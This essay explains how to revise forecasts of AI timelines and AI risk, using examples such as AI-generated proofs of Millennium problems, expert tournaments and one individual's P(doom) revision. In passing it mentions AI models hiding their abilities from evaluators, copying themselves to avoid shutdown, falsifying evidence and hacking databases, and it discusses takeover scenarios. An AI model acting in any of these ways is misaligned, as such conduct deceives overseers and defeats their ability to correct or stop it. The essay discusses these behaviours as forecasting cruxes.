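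A forecaster's estimate of the risk by a fixed date can rise over a decade without disasters, even though fewer years remain, if she was unsure at the start whether dangerous systems would arrive. Suppose that in 2026 she gives even odds that they will arrive in 2036 or not at all this century, which puts her estimate of the risk by 2100 at about 14%. If they do arrive in 2036, her estimate doubles to about 27%. People who cite the lack of disasters so far as a reason to lower an estimate need to say in how many of those years there were systems that could have caused one.

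### When a forecast date passes

For a timeline forecast, the correction for elapsed time has two steps. The forecaster cuts off the part of the distribution that has already gone by, then scales up what is left until it adds to 100%. If F(t) is the probability she originally gave to arrival by date t, and nothing has arrived by date s, the new probability is:

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested whether people do this correctly. In one of their problems, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running, and if it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. As the tourist waits without seeing a bus, the chance of one before midnight falls, but the chance of one in the next five minutes rises. By 11:45,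 the first has fallen from 60% to 43% and the second has risen from 10% to 14%. By 11:55, both are 20%, because only one interval is left.

Of 61 students who answered one question about long-term hope and one about the next interval, only 12 correctly said that long-term hope falls while hope for the next interval rises. None got all the numbers right. Many treated 60% as a fixed property of the bus system that waiting could not change. *Hope function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the correct reasoning to someone who checks every year whether anyone has created AI. That person can reasonably become less confident that AI will ever come and more confident that it will come next year.

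The median date moves later under this procedure even if the original forecast was good. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. His distribution gives a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

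If the current term ends in January 2029 without such a system, the 28% drops to zero and the other three figures are divided by 0.72. The next term then gets 49%, the one after it 18%, and later terms 33%. The median moves about three years later, to early 2033, just past the end of the next term. This shift would not mean that Kokotajlo had made a mistake, since he gave this outcome a 72% chance.

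In early 2026 his median was four years away, and in January 2029 it would again be four years away. To a critic, this looks like the old joke about technologies that are always twenty years away. Ord notes that most people hear a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints about *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a sharp prediction although it was meant as an illustration.

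Forecasting "twenty years away" every year isn't necessarily incoherent. It is the right forecast for someone certain that the event, if it hasn't happened yet, has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that only a constant hazard like this keeps the median remaining time the same from every starting point. The mistake is to stay certain of the rate as years pass without the event, since at 3.4% a year there is only a 12.5% chance of going sixty years without it. Someone who began with even odds between 3.4% and a tenth of that would, after those sixty years, give the higher rate only a 13% chance and expect a much longer wait.

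Readers can't tell from one revision alone which kind of forecaster made it, but they can by comparing it with the original distribution. Kokotajlo's published probabilities imply that if nothing happens before 2029, his median should then be early 2033. Anyone can calculate that date today and compare it with the one he gives in 2029. A later date would need an explanation beyond the passage of time. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" draws a new distribution each time, so the old one doesn't constrain the next estimate. AI forecasts as a group haven't followed that pattern. *Broad timelines* reproduces a chart in which the average wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, so the expected date moved some forty years earlier.

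Decades without AGI should also lower an estimate less than one might expect. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. If this person started with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, 65 years of failure would lower the yearly chance only to about 1 in 365. That gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Counting research effort instead of calendar years raises it to 8%, because the number of researchers was growing fast and the coming years would contain more attempts than past ones. Counting computing power raises it to 15%, though that version also allows for a later starting date. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, so these figures are only a starting point, and today's systems have long since made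 them out of date.

### Is humanity's survival evidence of low risk?

A record of survival is hard to use as evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be around to observe an extinction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has survived at least that long, however dangerous the universe is. On their view, Earth's long survival can't rule out that catastrophes sterilize a typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

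*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) made a similar claim about asteroids and supervolcanoes, that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate them. Its model, like the one in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has one probability that a catastrophe happens and another that humanity survives it. Suppose each period of history has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. A period then has a 5% chance of an eruption with survivors and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors will find eruptions in about 5/55, or one in eleven, of their past periods, although the true rate is one in two.

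Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. It gives the record survivors should expect if the rate is one in two, whereas they need to know which rate the record supports. Say they find 2 eruptions in 22 periods, neither of them fatal. At an eruption rate p, the probability of that particular history is:

p² × (1 − p)²⁰ × 0.1²

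The last factor, the chance of surviving both eruptions, is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is the formula for a coin landing heads twice in 22 flips. It is highest at p = 1/11, where it is about 5,000 times higher than at p = 1/2. If the rate were one in two, eruptions would look rarer than they are, but surviving 22 periods would also be extremely unlikely, and the two effects cancel out.

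The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only big fish is no evidence about small ones. Thomas replies that the holes may be evidence. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, large holes suggest that there are no small fish. He also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence of a low rate, and a human with the same geological data can do the same, because Jill has all the relevant information the human has.

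Thomas's position is stronger, because what a person should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that evidence still counts even if they couldn't have had any other. But his conclusion rests on a premise that philosophers dispute, that credences should be matched to known chances in ordinary situations, where people already know who they are. Others would start from an imagined state in which a person doesn't yet know which observer they are, which can give different answers when the number of observers depends on the outcome.

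The dispute matters less for AI than its scale suggests. Humanity's 200,000 years are strong evidence about natural extinction risks if Thomas is right, but only the last few of those years included anything like today's AI. In the earlier example with hazards of 2% and 0.1%, a forecaster who learns nothing from survival stays at 50% after ten quiet years, while one who follows Thomas moves to 45%. The objection also applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers, so it would not apply if AI killed a tenth of humanity.

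### Comparing two figures

Before comparing two published estimates, a reader should convert them to the same window. If the hazard is constant, a probability P over n years becomes, over m years:

1 − (1 − P)^(m/n)

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a much higher rate of risk than the 10% by 2100 that LEAP's median expert gave assuming rapid progress. Spread evenly over 74 years, LEAP's 10% is 1.4% per decade.

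A constant hazard is a poor assumption for AI, so it is better to use a source's estimates for intermediate dates where it gives them. LEAP's experts also gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Those figures put more of the risk in the earlier years and imply roughly 2% over the coming decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high. The gap would probably be wider if both estimates answered the same question, because LEAP's question also covered catastrophes short of extinction and assumed rapid progress.

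## Which new evidence should change an estimate, and by how much?

After correcting an estimate for elapsed time, a forecaster should change it further only in response to evidence. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Even astonishing news should leave the estimate unchanged if it is equally probable in both cases, because the ratio is then 1.

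Forecasters commonly make three mistakes with AI news. They react to events they already expected, count an event again each time somebody retells it, and change their risk estimates as much as their timeline forecasts. Events in mathematics in late 2026 make a good test case, because a panel of experts had made numerical forecasts about them a year earlier.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven math problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel estimated how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by given years. The median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

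On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude.

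A 60% chance of a solution by the end of 2040 corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 5.8% a year. At that rate, the median expert's forecast implies about a 6% chance of a solution by the date of the Navier–Stokes proof and about 7% by the date of the Riemann proof. The experts' own forecast for the end of 2027 was 10%, lower than the 13% that the constant rate gives. Working back from that 10% gives about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026.

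The definition of "solved" points the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which it does at least two years after publication. For the one problem solved before 2026, recognition took seven years. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the median expert also allowed seven years for recognition, their 60% by 2040 meant a 60% chance of a proof by 2033, which puts the chance of one by September 2026 at about 10%.

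International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. A forecaster has no reason to wait for that decision before updating an estimate, because the proofs already exist and the decision is about prize rules that predate AI's ability to produce them.

The median forecast for the event was somewhere between 4% and 10%, so it was a surprise when it happened, though good forecasters see plenty of 1-in-10 events occur. People closer to the work did no better. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had its model try all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "we didn't expect it to solve any."

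To decide how far to move an estimate, a forecaster needs to compare how probable the evidence was under two views. A low probability under one view isn't enough. The top quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Assuming a constant hazard rate, those views imply chances of about 12% and 2% for a solution by September 2026, a likelihood ratio of 6. Given such a solution, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now be 86% confident in the faster one.

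The experts also wrote down their reasons, and the proofs count against some of these more than others. Many experts who gave low forecasts doubted that the current kind of AI could produce the conceptual breakthroughs that a Millennium problem demands, or thought it would need an entirely new architecture. The proofs count heavily against that argument. Others relied on the Clay Institute's two-year wait, which the proofs don't affect. Experts who gave high forecasts often cited a statement from January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". A rival company's AI solved that problem twenty months later. Forecasters who had dismissed the statement as hype should give such statements a little more weight.

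### News that a forecaster already expected

In December 2024 Yudkowsky asked people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He told them to feel that way immediately instead of acting surprised later, since the news would eventually come if they lived long enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls the exchange in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had added at the time that some of the shock should wear off with each day that the expected date moved later, and return if the date moved closer. When the proof came, he "mostly did not update", because earlier results in mathematics had already prompted most of the update.

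Mowshowitz's amendment matters because someone already sure that AI would one day prove the hypothesis learns only from the date of the proof. The date surprised nearly everyone. A week earlier, Metaculus had forecast the proof for around 2035, and in July its forecast had been in the 2040s. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050".

Under the rule from Carlsmith's examples, new evidence can raise a credence to at most its old value divided by the probability previously given to the evidence. Someone who was 90% sure that a proof would come in 2026 can raise any other credence by at most a ninth when it arrives, while someone who gave it 5% could in principle raise one twentyfold. Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026. If the bet reflected his real opinion, he had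 given the proof at least a 50% chance, so it can at most double his other credences.

Real-money markets offer a test of the rule. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Someone who held both opinions could raise their P versus NP estimate to at most 5%/10%, or 50%. They could go that high only if they had been certain that, if P versus NP was going to be settled before 2028, some further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought 5% had been too low. If it was too low, part of the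 rise was a late correction prompted by the proof.

### One event, many reports

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers who maintain Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its mathematical library, Mathlib, jointly published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It certified that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code proved the correct statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), drawing partly on the Guardian and the Associated Press, reported this as two confirmations. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) also credited "two independent groups". A reader who saw all this coverage might think that half a dozen bodies had checked the proof.

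A retelling has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for anyone who already knows the original. Newspapers would have reported the statement whether or not the proof contained a hidden error. Suppose a reader thinks the statement is 20 times more likely if the proof is right than if it is wrong. Counting the statement and two articles about it as three confirmations would multiply the reader's odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, when the correct factor is 20.

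Repeated checks add evidence when they could fail independently. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. For the proof to be wrong, all of them would need bugs that happened to let through the same mistake.

Separate discoveries can also overlap as evidence. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". His shock at the mathematics may be justified, but a forecaster tracking the speed of AI had already seen the weaker result, the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of others within three months.

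The remedy is to ask how probable each item was given the earlier ones. Suppose the Navier–Stokes proof favoured fast progress over slow by a ratio of 6. Given that proof, a believer in fast progress might have put the chance of another by late November at 30%, and a believer in slow progress, already less sure of that view, might have put it at 15%. The Riemann proof then multiplies the ratio by 2, bringing it to 12. Treating the second proof as independent evidence of the same strength as the first would give 36.

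Evidence that has already been counted is hardest to spot when it reappears in someone else's forecast. When a well-informed commentator reacts to the Navier–Stokes proof by predicting superintelligence sooner, a reader who has already accounted for the proof should adjust their estimate only for what else the commentator knows or has worked out.

### Patel's revision

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an unusually explicit revision of this kind on 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

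Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that such systems show very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company just wants a training recipe that works. Persistently trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be far more useful in AI research. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend who is an AI researcher argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

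In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the mathematics educator of that name, Patel recalls asking him in 2023 whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, wouldn't be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel concedes that he was right. The new argument is more modest, since it requires mathematical skill to carry over only to AI research, a neighbouring field where researchers can also test results quickly.

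Patel also cites more direct evidence from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. This should change a forecast of automated AI research more than any theorem, because it doesn't depend on skill carrying over from another field. Patel also reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 over the summer. That is much weaker evidence, because spending would rise whether the agents were transforming research or were merely popular.

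The economist Robin Hanson doubts even the METR result. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, he lists reasons it might not predict future progress, such as a one-time jump or companies tuning their models to the measurements. He also expects gains in mathematics and coding to remain largely limited to those fields, because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills and AI has made little progress in most other jobs. If he is right, the proofs are strong evidence about mathematics, fair evidence about coding and weak evidence about everything else.

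Patel's case looks stronger for AI research than for "every field". His wider claim relies on automated research to produce whatever today's models lack, and proving a theorem doesn't test whether it can. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

### From faster progress to greater danger

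The earlier forecaster's numbers illustrate how a timeline revision like Patel's should change a risk estimate. She gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by some date and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, for a total risk of 6%. Suppose, generously, that the news from mathematics favours arrival by that date with the full likelihood ratio of 6. Her odds on arrival rise from 6:4 to 36:4, or 90%, and if the 10% stays the same, her risk estimate rises to 9%.

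If she applied the ratio of 6 directly to her risk estimate, the odds would go from 6:94 to 36:94, a risk of 28%. That would be correct only if the proofs were six times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By her own figures, they are only about one and a half times as probable, because most worlds in which advanced AI arrives avoid catastrophe.

Evidence that powerful AI is coming can change a risk estimate more when the deadline is near, because AI's arrival by then is less certain. Karger's sceptics were already 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100, so even complete certainty would raise their 0.1% estimate only to 0.11%. Suppose instead that a forecaster gave a 10% chance to advanced AI by 2030, and a 10% chance to a catastrophe by then if it came. Evidence with the same ratio of 6 would raise that forecaster's total risk from 1% to 4%.

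Faster progress can also make advanced AI more dangerous, because people have less time to prepare. In LEAP's 2026 answers, the median expert gave a 10% risk by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average expert had earlier given the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Treating every other scenario as slow gives a rough overall risk of 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. A likelihood ratio of 6, which is a generous reading of the proofs, raises the chance of the rapid scenario to 64% and the overall risk to 7.1%, not quite double the earlier figure.

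To go further, a forecaster has to assume something about conduct, perhaps that such systems would act against people or that people would use them to do great harm, and that nobody would manage to stop them. The proofs are little evidence for this, since either an obedient model or a treacherous one could have found them. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes remarks from October in which Patel makes such an assumption. He finds a takeover "very plausible" if future AIs, far more numerous and capable than people, are as willing as today's to falsify evidence and attack other institutions. Tests of how models behave would provide evidence about that willingness.

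Two forecasters treated the questions separately in a debate that Patel hosted later in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, co-author of the paper on Laplace's rule, gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They disagreed separately about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Another theorem might narrow their disagreement about an intelligence explosion but would do little to settle how AIs would treat people.

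Yudkowsky reads the Riemann proof as a much graver sign. He called it the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He argues that the same methods should make AI good at anything testable, including improving AI. This is again an argument about timelines. For him it is also an argument about catastrophe, because he already believes that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Any increase in the chance of superintelligence by a given date therefore raises his estimate of the risk by nearly as much. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if superintelligence is built can accept everything he says about the proof and raise their estimate by only a tenth of that increase.

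### Does being right about AI progress lend weight to a risk estimate?

If people who forecast AI progress well also tended to give high estimates of AI risk, their record would be a reason to take those estimates more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a test of this. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known.

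Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the mathematics olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
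| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each line, the experts' probability is between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this overcounts the evidence, because all four results reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected. The correct ratio is between that of a single question (2 to 4) and 65, and is probably closer to the low end.

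The results on climate technology further weaken the case for favoring the experts. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

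Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than the least accurate ones. The comparison could have missed a real link, because there were few questions, many had nothing to do with AI, and most participants had similar scores. For now, though, anyone who cites the olympiad result as a reason to trust the experts' risk estimates over the superforecasters' is assuming a link that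 the tournament data don't show.

For one of the tournament's questions, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Choosing the evidence in advance

A forecaster who decides beforehand which events would change her mind, and by how much, is less likely to fit the evidence to a conclusion she already likes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with the 22 forecasters whose estimates Karger described, eleven sceptical and eleven concerned. Over eight weeks, they read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates and would usually be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

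The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, and many said the arguments were not what had moved them. Measured in odds, both shifts were small and similar in size, with the sceptics rising by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned falling by a factor of 1.33. Percentage points make it look as if only the concerned side moved. The two groups' odds still differed about 200-fold at the end.

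Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned side's failure to persuade skilled forecasters is some evidence against its case, but not the strong evidence that one reader of the institute's summary took it to be, because the organizers had picked the sceptics for their strong disagreement.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years went by without one. Otherwise, the concerned cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI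 systems caught seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong cruxes for either side. That fits the arithmetic above, in which even a Millennium proof moved a risk estimate only modestly.

The institute points out that there was no reason to expect one crux to close most of such a gap. If two people agreed that one answer would probably bring them together, and roughly agreed on what that answer would be, they would already disagree less. An average can also hide improbable events that would matter a great deal, such as the METR finding for the sceptics, so the institute suggests searching separately for these "red and green flags".

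One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Treating peers' changes of mind as evidence is reasonable if those peers will have seen things the forecaster has missed. But if everyone is reacting to the same headlines, or to each other, the forecaster may count the same evidence twice, as with the retelling problem.

The study had no good way to combine its cruxes because the institute didn't know how strongly their answers were correlated. For example, if evaluators find AI seeking power, then AI can probably also write and deploy other AI. The institute's conditional trees project addresses this by asking AI experts for a branching set of questions that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. Each later question has a separate probability for each possible set of earlier answers, and each path through the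 tree ends in its own risk estimate.

A hypothetical forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might draw up a small tree of questions. She first asks whether, by 2028, evaluators will have caught a leading model hiding its abilities, and then whether, by 2030, developers will have a reliable way to detect this.

| Model caught hiding abilities? | Reliable detection? | Probability of this path | Risk estimate |
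|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% | 8% |
| Yes | No | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% | 5% |
| No | No | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% | 10% |

The average of the four estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%, as the martingale property requires. If both answers are bad, her estimate rises to 24%. If she had considered the questions separately, a model caught hiding its abilities would have raised her estimate to 16%, multiplying the odds by 1.7, and a failure to develop detection would have raised it to about 19%, multiplying the odds by 2.1. Applying both multipliers would have raised it to 28%, which is too high because it counts the overlap between the two pieces of bad news twice.

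Trees like this need people to give sensible conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that such forecasts have a known flaw, because they reflect correlation as well as cause. For example, a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election may be gloomy only because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already failing. This is a serious problem for a government choosing a policy, but it is harmless for someone revising an estimate, who wants to know what an event indicates, whether or not it causes anything.

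AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and could in principle fill in conditional trees with thousands of branches. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

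## When an estimate changes, how can evidence be told from drift in opinion?

The calculations so far go from a piece of evidence to the revision it justifies. Readers of published forecasts usually start with the revision and have to work out how much of it is a response to evidence.

A reader can separate evidence from opinion drift by starting from the old estimate and updating one thing at a time, recalculating after each step. The reader first corrects for elapsed time, then for any change in the wording, the method or the people answering, and then adds the identifiable new evidence. Any remaining gap between the result and the new estimate is opinion drift. Part of that drift may be a sound response to something nobody wrote down.

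### Taking one revision apart

Few people publish enough detail for readers to tell whether evidence or drift changed their estimates. Liam Robins is an exception. His first estimate, made in June 2025 while he was a mathematics student at George Washington University, put the probability that AI will doom humanity at 3.38%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), he explained what had changed since. He isn't an authority on AI risk and says he isn't especially confident in the number, but anyone can redo his calculations.

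Robins works from the podcaster Liron Shapira's list of eleven claims, each of which, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom. Examples are that AGI isn't coming soon and that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. He assigns probabilities to most of them and combines these into what he calls his inside view, which was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026.

In 2025 he thought 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by three factors: 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The factors multiply to 0.09, and 37.5% × 0.09 = 3.38%. In 2026 he dropped the factors for failed prophecies and unworried insiders. He also stopped multiplying by 0.2 and instead averaged his own figure with the superforecasters' 0.88%, giving theirs 60% of the weight:

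0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as taking a weighted average of that probability and zero, with 80% of the weight on zero. A reader can therefore move from the old method to the new one in small steps.

| Step | Estimate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 estimate | 3.38% | |
| Drop the factor for failed prophecies | 4.50% | +1.1 |
| Drop the factor for unworried insiders | 7.50% | +3.0 |
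| Cut the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% | 15.00% | +7.5 |
| Use their actual figure, 0.88%, instead of zero | 15.53% | +0.5 |
| Put in the new inside view, 42.22% | 17.42% | +1.9 |

On this accounting, the new inside view supplies 1.9 of the 14 points. But it gets that much only because it comes last. If Robins had kept his old method and changed only the inside view, he would have reached 42.22% × 0.09 = 3.8%, a rise of 0.4 points. (He called his factors Bayes factors, which should multiply odds and not probabilities. His old discount cut his odds to about a seventeenth, and the same cut would turn 42.22% into 4.1%, a rise of 0.7 points.)

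The split between the new inside view and the new method depends on which change is counted first, because their effects multiply. The inside view rose by 4.7 points. The old method passed on 9% of any such rise, and the new one passes on 40%. The difference, about 1.5 points, exists only because both changed, so it can't be credited to either alone. An honest account gives the split in both orders. It also helps to compare odds. The new inside view multiplies Robins's odds by about 1.13 if it is counted first and 1.15 if it is counted last, out of a total increase of about sixfold. Either way, most of the revision comes from the change of method, as Robins says.

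Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale matters far more than the new inside view. Averaging the log odds of the same two figures, with the same weights, gives 4.9%.

### What counts as evidence in his account

Changes of method can be hard to separate from responses to new evidence. Robins dropped the factor for insiders partly because he now thinks it was naive, which is a change of method. But he also cites a July 2026 statement, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, that called on the US government to help pace AI development. That is new evidence about what insiders think, and nobody can say how many of the 3 points it accounts for. He trusts superforecasters less partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold, although accuracy on near-term questions in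 that tournament did not predict who gave high or low estimates of risk.

The inside view also mixes evidence with opinion. Robins lowered his estimate of the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, citing a year of progress in AI agents and mathematics. He raised his estimate of the chance that people could identify and stop a rogue AI from 20% to 30%, because a series of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents had got the attention of companies and officials. He also lowered his estimate of the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, citing models that did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into databases. But he calls that evidence fairly weak and says that his "vibes" had also shifted.

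Robins may have moved most of the way to his new figure before the events he later cited, which suggests another cause. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Shapira about three weeks after the June estimate, he said he could plausibly be argued down to 20% or even 15% on that claim, though he wanted to hear the other side first.

In the same debate, Shapira challenged Robins's discounts, and Robins raised his overall estimate from about 3% to 8%. His 2026 post starts from 3.38% and omits this step. The rise from 3.38% to 8% and the rise from 8% to 17.42% each multiply the odds by roughly two and a half, so about half of what looks like a year's revision happened in one conversation. An argument can be a good reason to revise, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the whole change reflected the news of 2026.

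A smaller revision in June 2025 has a much clearer cause. Robins had first published an estimate of 2.76%. After reading one Anthropic paper on misaligned behaviour, he lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15% and changed nothing else, which raised his estimate to 3.38%.

The effect of elapsed time can't be isolated, because the forecast's end date changed. The 2025 estimate was for doom by 2040, but in 2026 he compared his inside view with the superforecasters' figure for 2050.

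### Fresh samples

Changes in a group's estimate are harder to interpret because the people answering may also change. In a repeated cross-section, a survey team puts the same question to a new sample of people each time, whereas in a matched panel it returns to the same people.

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier, after moving by one year in the previous six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also reports answers to a very similar question, about when machines could fully take over every occupation.

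| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
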